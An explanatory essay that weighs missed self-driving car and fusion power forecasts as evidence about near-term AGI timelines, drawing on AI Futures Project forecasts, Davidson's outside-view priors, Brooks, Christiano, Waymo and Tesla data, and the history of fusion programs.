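# Do missed self-driving car and fusion timelines argue against near-term AGI forecasts?

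## What is the argument, and how can failed forecasts count as evidence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Nobody has built it yet, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Those who expect it soonest point to the rapid improvement of language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents, which learn by predicting text. Skeptics point to earlier technologies that missed their predicted dates. Technology companies promised self-driving cars by about 2020, and physicists have expected power stations running on nuclear fusion, the reaction that heats the sun, since the 1950s. Driverless taxis reached some cities years late, and fusion power has still not reached the grid.

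Journalists often make the comparison. Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025) that the AI industry felt a lot like the self-driving industry of 2018. That year, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. A month after Lee's article, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) made the broader complaint that the industry keeps promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". Its examples included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had just called AGI "probably a handful of years away".

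Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Well-informed people confidently forecast dates for self-driving cars and fusion power, and the dates passed without the technology.
2. Forecasts of near-term AGI resemble those forecasts in the ways that matter. Insiders with money and reputations at stake make them, on the strength of impressive demonstrations, before anyone has finished the hard part.
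3. A forecast that resembles a group of failed forecasts deserves less trust than its own details would earn it.
4. So forecasts of near-term AGI deserve a discount.

The conclusion is weaker than it often sounds. It is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028, and it leaves the size of the discount open. Few people dispute that the forecast dates were missed, so most of the disagreement is about whether the resemblance in premise 2 is real.

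Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without relying on resemblance. Brooks reasoned that an AI with human-level abilities should be able to drive a car, so AGI should not arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, was by then saying the cars might take 30 to 50 years, and on Brooks's reasoning AGI could hardly come sooner. This version of the argument depends on self-driving cars staying decades away and on a definition of AGI that includes driving. Some current forecasts are about office work only.

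### What the forecasts now claim

The most detailed short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than keep the best humans and have no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They define this milestone as beating top experts at virtually all tasks and treat it as AGI.

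A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%, so their forecast had missed by being too slow. Cotra (2026) interpreted the METR report similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

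The group's earlier dates had moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several years of medians from two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

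| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

During 2025, these forecasts seemed to be slipping in the familiar way. Kokotajlo moved his date more than three years later in the space of twelve months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI in the years before then. Then coding agents improved faster than the group expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier.

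A skeptic can fairly say that dates that change this much are not worth much. But an estimate that moves in both directions as evidence comes in differs from a promise that only slips, and the group never presented a date as certain. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave 80% ranges for when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

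Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also measured a lag in their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Even at the lower figure, progress takes only about one and a half times as long as predicted. Others who follow the field closely are more cautious about the new dates. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

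### Inside view, outside view and the choice of cases

Lifland and colleagues mostly take what forecasters call the inside view. They project forward from the particulars of AI research, such as how much faster programmers work with AI help. The argument from cars and fusion uses the outside view, which sets the particulars aside and predicts from how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in the 1970s while studying why people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know their earlier projects ran late. They recommended starting from the record of a reference class, meaning a set of similar projects, and only then adjusting for the details of the current one.

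But every case belongs to many classes, which can support different conclusions. AGI is a technology that insiders promised soon, like fusion. It is also a goal of an established scientific field, and such fields often reach their goals. And forecasts of AGI are forecasts about AI, which have a recent record of their own. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress than happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at forecasts for 2025 alone and found that some were too high, though its author thought the overshoot was too small to call for much rethinking. The record of recent AI forecasts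 can therefore support either side, depending on the period and what was being forecast.

Self-driving cars and fusion have another weakness as a reference class, which is that people remember them because they were late. Someone building a fair class would have to choose technologies without looking at their outcomes, and would include some that arrived on time and that nobody now mentions.

### What a missed date is evidence of

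A forecast can fail for quite different reasons, and each reason carries over to AGI under different conditions.

A missed forecast can be evidence that the forecaster was not credible. Founders raising money, including those of AI companies, have reasons to name early dates. Their forecasts are the easiest to justify discounting, and Todd's scoring suggests roughly by how much. Company leaders were the main group that erred on the optimistic side, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The discount should be smaller for forecasters without the same incentives. In *Self-driving car bets*, Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher who had bet on the cars, noticed that insiders in the two fields lean in opposite directions. People working on self-driving had tended to think a 30% chance by July 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers whose track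 records Christiano most respected thought 30% by July 2033 was too low. The slow arrival of the cars did temper Christiano's own forecast, but he still put the chance of truly drastic change within ten years at 30% or more.

A missed date can also show that the final gains in reliability were harder to achieve than they looked. A car may handle nearly every trip and still fail too often for anyone to remove the driver. This is evidence about AGI to the extent that the work AGI would do tolerates errors as poorly as driving does. A program that proposes a hundred research ideas can be useful even if ninety are bad, provided someone or something can check them.

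The technology may also have worked but spread slowly because of factories, permits and costs. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until developers have a system with some capability from the time until that system affects the physical world. Slow spread is evidence about the second, but very weak evidence about when a laboratory will first have AGI running on its own computers, which is what most of the forecasts above are about.

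### A number for the outside view

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the most careful attempt to turn the outside view into a probability. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth meeting founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

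The method treats each year as a trial that might produce AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating such a chance. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success and lowers that chance after each failure. After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years through 2036.

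Davidson rejects that figure because Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability. Applied at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given even odds of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore makes the first-trial probability adjustable. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the annual chance starts at 1 in 100 and a hundred years pass without success. The estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, 1 in 110 with ten, and 1 in 1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds one virtual success the most reasonable setting.

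With that choice the arithmetic is short. Call the first-trial probability 1/*m*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*m* + *n*). Multiplying together the chances of failing in each of the next *k* years, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

*k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson's preferred value is *m* = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%. The value of *m* is, to within a year, how long someone in 1956 would have expected to wait for even odds of success.

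Everything then hangs on *m*, and this is where other technologies come in. The Open Philanthropy report, as Davidson wrote it for that grantmaking foundation, uses four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and draws a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He considers this class the most relevant.
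- **Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** If ten of them would be transformative, and fewer than one is likely to arrive every two decades, the figure for each must be below 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Counting two in history gives a ceiling of 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 open ones falls each year. The data are the best of the four and, in Davidson's view, the least relevant.

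Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He adds that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

Fusion would belong in the first class, as an unfinished project missing from a list of successes. Davidson knew the list had this bias and tried to allow for it in the 1/300. If a skeptic thinks the allowance is too small and triples *m* to 900, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 1.6%. Raising *m* is the only way to include a failure in another field in the calculation. Self-driving cars fit the method less well, because it counts how long a technology took, regardless of what anyone promised. A car that arrives years after its announced date still counts as a success, and may even justify a smaller *m*.

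AGI's absence so far also hardly matters to someone who started out expecting to wait centuries for it. At *m* = 300, six years without AGI, from 2021 to 2026, lower the chance that it arrives in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

A trial need not be a year. Davidson also ran the calculation with each 1% increase in the total research effort as a trial, and with each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials fit in before 2036, and the estimates for AGI by that year rise:

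| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Weighing these together, and leaving some room for AGI being impossible, Davidson arrived at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% defensible.

One objection is that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, because AI research since 1956 can be divided into yearly or monthly trials. This is a serious problem for Laplace's rule, since switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. Davidson instead starts with a meaningful probability, such as a 10% chance of AGI within the first 20 years, and chooses the first-trial probability to match, so the length of a trial makes no real difference.

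The method also implies that 1957 was the most likely year for AGI, which is absurd. Davidson accepts this and tries a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the 4.2% estimate rises to 5.4% if AGI needs two achievements and 6.9% if it needs a hundred, so the problem has little effect on the estimates for later years.

The better defense is that the framework only sets a starting probability. As Davidson says, it leaves out any evidence of how close AI has come. The starting probability for the single year 2027 is 1/370. Raising that to even odds, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, takes evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI is coming that year as if it is not. The skeptic with *m* = 900 needs evidence about 970 times as likely, so counting fusion's failure in this way means the evidence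 for AGI in 2027 must be between two and three times as strong. Trials based on computing power give a higher starting probability, so weaker evidence is enough. Fusion's failure could do more damage to the case if what went wrong with fusion or the cars gives reason to doubt the evidence itself.

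## What happened to the self-driving car forecasts, and what do skeptics conclude from them?

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison to AGI than fusion is, because they also depend on machine learning and several of the same people have forecast both. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a table of twenty forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, but by Brooks's reading none of the twenty had come true by then, and executives had retracted some of them. Brooks chose the forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so they are not a random sample of what experts believed.

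The count also depends on what "self-driving" means. In 2017 people mostly pictured a car they could own and send anywhere. Engineers call a car Level 5 if it never needs a human driver, and Level 4 if it needs none within a limited area or in suitable weather. Companies have introduced taxi services in certain cities, at or near Level 4. No company claims to have reached Level 5.

### Elon Musk's dates

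The best-known promises came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quoted several that the journalist Victor Luckerson had collected. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In 2019 he promised that by the following year there would be a million cars that nobody would need to watch. Brooks predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. Tesla opened its taxi service only in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

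Musk then made larger promises for 2026. In May 2025, he expected hundreds of thousands of Teslas to be driving themselves in the United States by the end of 2026 (AP, *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas*). In January 2026, he called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" and said Tesla's robotaxis would be "very widespread" in the country by the end of the year (Quartz, 2026).

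Tesla has made progress since. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars seemed to be running without safety monitors. By October, Tesla's cars had covered 558,000 driverless miles in their best week (Electrek, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Spread over 200,000 cars, that would be less than three miles each, so the promise for 2026 will fail by a wide margin. On December 3 Musk made a new promise, saying he was 99% confident that driverless Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is “99% Confident” Tesla’s Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). The version that customers can use in their own cars still needs a supervising driver.

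Musk's dates for AI have moved in a similar way. *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reported an early prediction, whose deadline passed in July 2025. In 2022 Musk named 2029 as the year for AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of current AI methods, responded with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which he brought up the self-driving record and offered to bet $100,000 against the date.

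In April 2024, Musk expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). In January 2026, he thought it might come by the end of that year and "no later than next year" (NDTV, 2026). In August, he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared this with the 2024 forecast and complained that Musk had quietly moved the date back by two years.

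In 2015 Elon Musk said full autonomy was two years away, and in December 2026 he said it was about one year away. In April 2024 he said AI that beats any human was 20 months away, and in August 2026 he put a similar milestone 16 months away. When someone's forecast date stays one or two years ahead for a decade, it is almost no help in predicting when the technology will arrive. Musk may eventually be right about either one, but his AGI dates deserve very little weight.

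How far to extend this discount to other forecasters depends on what they have in common with Musk. Musk profits when people believe his dates, because autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, as Ehsan noted. Marcus argues that journalists treat the heads of AI companies just as gently. That is a fair reason to discount their forecasts too, and it fits their record of naming dates that are too early, but it is a much weaker reason to discount people who have no product to sell, publish probabilities and explain their revisions. The record varies even within the car industry. Brooks, a skeptic, credits Waymo with a record of meeting its promises about new cities.

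### What Waymo delivered

Waymo's early hopes were also far too high. Urmson, its former leader, hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a license. In 2019 Waymo was still running a trial in Phoenix for 400 approved riders, with safety drivers in the cars. In August 2023 California's regulator let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise operate around the clock across San Francisco. Cruise suspended its service within months, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors closed Cruise down in December 2024.

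Waymo kept expanding, from three cities at the start of 2025 to five at the end. On September 2, 2026, it began accepting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). These openings are gradual, and Waymo announced only in mid-October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car through the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

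Waymo's driverless service is now large, but still much smaller than planned in 2018. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used regulators' data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Electrek reported that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver since 2020. But Brooks quoted an August 2025 tally of only about 1,800 cars in Waymo's fleet, which had once been expected to add 62,000 minivans.

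It is also unclear how good a business this is. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have expanded its fleet faster than demand grew, or it may have sent cars to explore new areas before opening service there. Either way, empty cars cost money to run and sometimes need help from staff.

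### Edge cases and hidden help

Marcus has argued since 2016 that driverless cars struggle with edge cases, the unusual situations that rarely appear in a system's training data. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* repeated the argument just after California's 2023 decision. Ordinary driving supplies huge amounts of data, so a car soon performs impressively on a clear day in Palo Alto, and onlookers conclude that the job is almost finished. But each rare situation supplies very little data, and new ones keep coming. Within a week of the decision, a driverless car in San Francisco had got stuck in concrete. Marcus argues that a person who comes across a parade can work out that it is best to wait, while a system that relies on similar past examples may be confused by the crowd. Marcus expects the same trouble in medicine, home robots and language models.

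Marcus's other argument concerns remote assistance, in which human staff outside the car advise it when it cannot resolve a situation. After Cruise revealed how much its cars relied on such staff, he called the technology "remotely-assisted driving" in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* and compared it to ordinary driver assistance with the human moved out of the car. He concluded that if more than $100 billion had failed to produce a car that drives alone, dreams of AGI happening soon were "likely wildly unrealistic".

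Marcus complained at the time that nobody had published good figures on remote help, but some now exist. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about four for every hundred rides and one every 200 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be one every ten hours. Brooks had written in January that people believed such help came every few miles, and Marcus had worried about cars that needed it hourly. The count may miss advice that staff gave while a car was moving, but it suggests that Waymo's cars do nearly all of the driving themselves.

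Even if self-driving cars rarely need human help on average, many can need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Brooks, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo paused the service. It has since changed the software so that cars receive information about outages and can proceed more decisively. Waymo had enough staff for a normal day but not for an unusual event that affected the whole fleet, which is close to what Marcus had been warning about.

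Marcus's forecast for the industry has been less accurate. He thought people would probably see the industry as an "epic fail" within a few years, but Waymo now gives about 51,000 rides a day in California alone. He was right to doubt that Tesla owners would soon be sending their own cars out as taxis.

The remote staff matter to AGI forecasts mainly because of how people define AGI. An AI that completed 96 of every 100 office tasks alone and asked a person about the other four could change the economy a great deal, but it wouldn't meet a definition that requires it to do virtually everything. Skeptics who point to the last few percent have a good argument against forecasts of complete automation, but that argument does little to weaken forecasts that AI will soon do most of the work.

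### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks argues that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, which he considers a very low bound. He takes the timeline for self-driving cars from Urmson's estimate of "30 to 50 years". Counted from 2019, that would put AGI in 2049 at the earliest.

Brooks may have misread the number. A commenter on his post quoted a fuller version from another interview, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks answered that Urmson was clearly talking about Level 5. But the small deployments did arrive roughly on that schedule, and the quotation reads more naturally as a forecast of when the cars would become common. If so, it sets no minimum on how long it takes to build an AI that can drive, since a laboratory could have one decades before most cars do.

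Brooks has since drawn much the same distinction. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued in August 2026 that people make bad predictions because they jump between four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years or more to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A rush of improvements often follows, with a major new one every six months or so.
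- **Hype.** An idea can go from obscurity to the daily business press within months.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 he finds Waymo's fleet still tiny beside the number of cars in San Francisco.
- **Reshaping the economy.** Electrification, air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

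When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake, which he said everyone had also made about his earlier examples. This outside-view argument is strong against predictions that AI will remake the whole economy within a year or two of a breakthrough. It is much weaker against forecasts of when AGI will first exist, because those concern research, and Brooks agrees that research can move very fast once an idea works. By his own account, the idea behind today's neural networks took about sixty years to mature, so most of the slow part may already be over.

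### Scoring the skeptic

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions of his own, and he has graded them every year since. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He expected driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, which proved correct. He expected them in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028, and Waymo would have to add 36 cities to its September total by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. His forecasts were much better than the executives'. But the format favors pessimists, because a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct even if the technology never arrives.

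Brooks's clearest miss was his forecast that no self-driving taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited part of one city, before 2032. At the start of 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He disputes that it counts, because humans help the cars remotely and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do, rarely dropping him right at his house.

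In August, however, Brooks relaxed the rules for his 50-city forecast in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), agreeing to count services with remote operators. If the same rule applies to the 2032 forecast, only the complaint about stopping places remains, which seems minor compared with eight years. Brooks wrote in January that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". But by October, Tesla's best week in Austin had reached 438,000 driverless miles, above Waymo's spring average of 406,000 there.

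### A lost bet and a small update

In 2016, Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance that people could hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen bets at even odds, which he lost. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been reasonable given what he knew in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%.

Christiano's account of the period differs sharply from the usual story that the industry fooled itself. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three people he asked who worked on self-driving said it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. His account is compatible with Brooks's table, because executives were speaking publicly to customers and investors, while Christiano was asking people for odds. But his evidence is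 a few conversations with people he happened to know. If they were typical, the lesson of self-driving cars is to rely on engineers' forecasts instead of executives'. That lesson helps AGI skeptics less than they might expect, because the AGI researchers Christiano trusts most lean toward earlier dates than he does.

Christiano also doubts that driving is so easy that AI should master it well before science or engineering. Evolution made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so these skills feel effortless to us but may be very hard to build. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. If driving is at least as hard as engineering, Brooks's "very low bound" is not a low bound, and AI could become a superb programmer before it becomes a reliable driver.

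Christiano also doesn't expect every job to demand a driver's reliability. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the main challenge is avoiding a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. A software engineer can test and review code, and fix errors before they do harm. This answers Marcus well where work is easy to check, but less well in medicine, one of Marcus's own examples. Christiano concedes that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expects the same throughout machine learning. He says the experience made him trust skeptical starting assumptions slightly more. Someone who gives an event about even odds should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen.

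After losing, Christiano's new median forecast was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities within about two and a half years, or by roughly the start of 2026. Waymo was in five cities at that point and passed ten sometime before the September expansion, so the forecast was at most eight months too early. The miss is somewhat larger if a city counts only once anyone there can ride, or if some of Waymo's cities are too small to qualify.

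Reaching ten cities took a little over ten years from his first bet in early 2016, instead of a little over seven, or about 1.4 times as long. That is close to the lag Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded *AI 2027*. Tesla has yet to fulfill Musk's two-year forecast from 2015, though more than five times that long has passed.

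## What do fusion power and earlier AI forecasts add to the comparison?

Fusion has a much longer record of missed dates than self-driving cars, and there is an old joke that it is thirty years away and always will be. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the joke to a 1990 issue of BusinessWeek, where the physicist Robert Park quoted it as an existing saying. The number used to vary. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* includes an account from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away and one from 1986 that put it 25 to 30 years away. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, recalled a different pattern from sixty years in the field, in which the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on.

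Official forecasts fit Turchi's version well. In 1976, when fusion research was about 25 years old, a demonstration reactor was 22 years away under the main US plan. By 1995, research was about 45 years old. According to a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, the US program was then aiming for a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, 45 years later.

### The 1976 plan

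The 1976 forecast was more careful than the joke suggests. In ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the US government's energy research agency gave five dates for a demonstration reactor, depending on how much money the program received:

| Funding path | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | possibly never |
| Moderate growth | early 21st century |
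| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | around 1990 |

The agency estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or about $75 billion today. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, just before the energy crisis ended. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* recounts that the government never implemented the law and that funding fell instead.

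It would be unfair to count 1998 as an ordinary miss, because ERDA made that date conditional on funding that was never provided. The agency warned that on the lowest funding path "a practical fusion power system might never be built". People who dropped the condition and promised fusion by 2000 were wrong mainly about whether there would be political support to fund it.

Lack of funding doesn't fully explain the missed timeline, though. The reference case needed four large tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in place with magnets. The United States built only the first, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). Its designers hoped it would release as much fusion energy as it took to heat the fuel, but it released a little over a quarter of that. Since the one machine that was funded fell short, the later ones would probably have taken longer than planned even with full funding.

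Some AGI forecasts are conditional too. The one from Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments did slow it, a missed date would be weak evidence about how well the forecasters had understood the technology.

### A trend that stalled

Fusion progress followed a measured trend that was very good for decades. This weakens an argument that defenders of short AGI timelines often make, that AI differs from fusion because AI progress follows measured trends.

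The usual measure of progress in fusion is the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's temperature *T*, density *n* and energy confinement time *τ*. The confinement time is roughly how long the fuel would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. The fuel must be hot enough for its nuclei to collide and fuse, dense enough for them to meet often, and insulated well enough to keep its heat. The physicist John Lawson worked out the underlying requirement in 1955. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) derives it by balancing the heat entering the fuel against the heat leaving it.

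Nuclei collide in pairs, so fusion power per cubic meter grows with the square of density. Write it as *n*²*F*/4, where *F* depends on temperature. In the standard fuel, a mix of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, about a fifth of that power stays behind and heats the fuel. Call this fraction *f*. External heating supplies the rest, and the gain *Q* is fusion power divided by external heating. The fuel loses heat as radiation, at a rate *Cn*²√*T*, and by leakage, at a rate 3*nT*/*τ*. Setting gains equal to losses and rearranging gives

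*nTτ* = 3*T*² / [(*f* + 1/*Q*)*F*/4 − *C*√*T*].

The right-hand side is the triple product needed to reach a given gain, *Q*, at a given temperature. *Q* = 1 is breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical power plant would need a *Q* of at least 20 with magnets, or 100 with lasers.

Nuclear News (2002) reported that the fusion power produced in laboratories had risen 100-million-fold in 20 years, to more than 10 million watts by the mid-1990s, which means it doubled about every nine months. Part of the increase came from switching to deuterium-tritium fuel, which reacts far more readily than the deuterium that most experiments had used. But the triple product, which doesn't depend on that switch, still doubled about every two years from the late 1960s.

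Tokamak records for triple product and gain have stood since the 1990s. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) still lists TFTR's 1996 result as the highest triple product in a tokamak. The best tokamak gain dates from 1997, when the Joint European Torus (JET) reached about two thirds of breakeven. JET's last runs, in 2021 and 2023, reached gains of 0.33 and 0.37, but they were meant to sustain fusion for longer rather than beat the record.

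Physicists still had reason to expect larger tokamaks to perform better. They predict the performance of larger machines with power laws fitted to existing ones. In the standard version, from 1999, confinement time rises nearly in proportion to the electric current in the fuel and with roughly the square of the machine's radius, and falls as heating power increases. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has about twice JET's radius, so size alone should lengthen confinement about fourfold. That prediction is untested because ITER is unfinished, and testing it requires a project costing more than €20 billion and taking decades.

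Laser fusion missed its forecast by ten years even though the money arrived on time. The US National Ignition Facility got its full-size machine, and computer simulations suggested that it would pass breakeven by 2012, but it didn't do so until December 2022. Wurzel and Hsu record a gain of 1.5 for that shot and 4.13 for one in April 2025. Those gains compare fusion energy only with the laser light that hits the target, and leave out the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers use.

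The triple product can also be misleading. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a value that would normally correspond to breakeven, but its fuel was far too cold. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. A machine with an excellent triple product could also be too expensive or unreliable to be a useful power station.

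Fusion therefore shows that a measured trend doesn't make a forecast safe. But the stall in the magnetic trend was foreseeable, because everyone knew how large the next machine had to be. Anyone extending a trend in AI should ask how much the next step costs and how long it takes to build.

### Fusion schedules in late 2026

ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to start the machine in 2016. The 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the project is now about six months ahead of that schedule and should have all nine sections of the reactor vessel in place by spring 2027.

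Private companies promise electricity much sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses stronger magnets to make its tokamaks smaller. It once planned to have its test machine, SPARC, running in 2025. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reported that SPARC was still being assembled and that the company's first power plant was due on the grid in the early 2030s. Helion and TAE Technologies have also promised commercial plants by then, as Gibney (2026) noted in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*.

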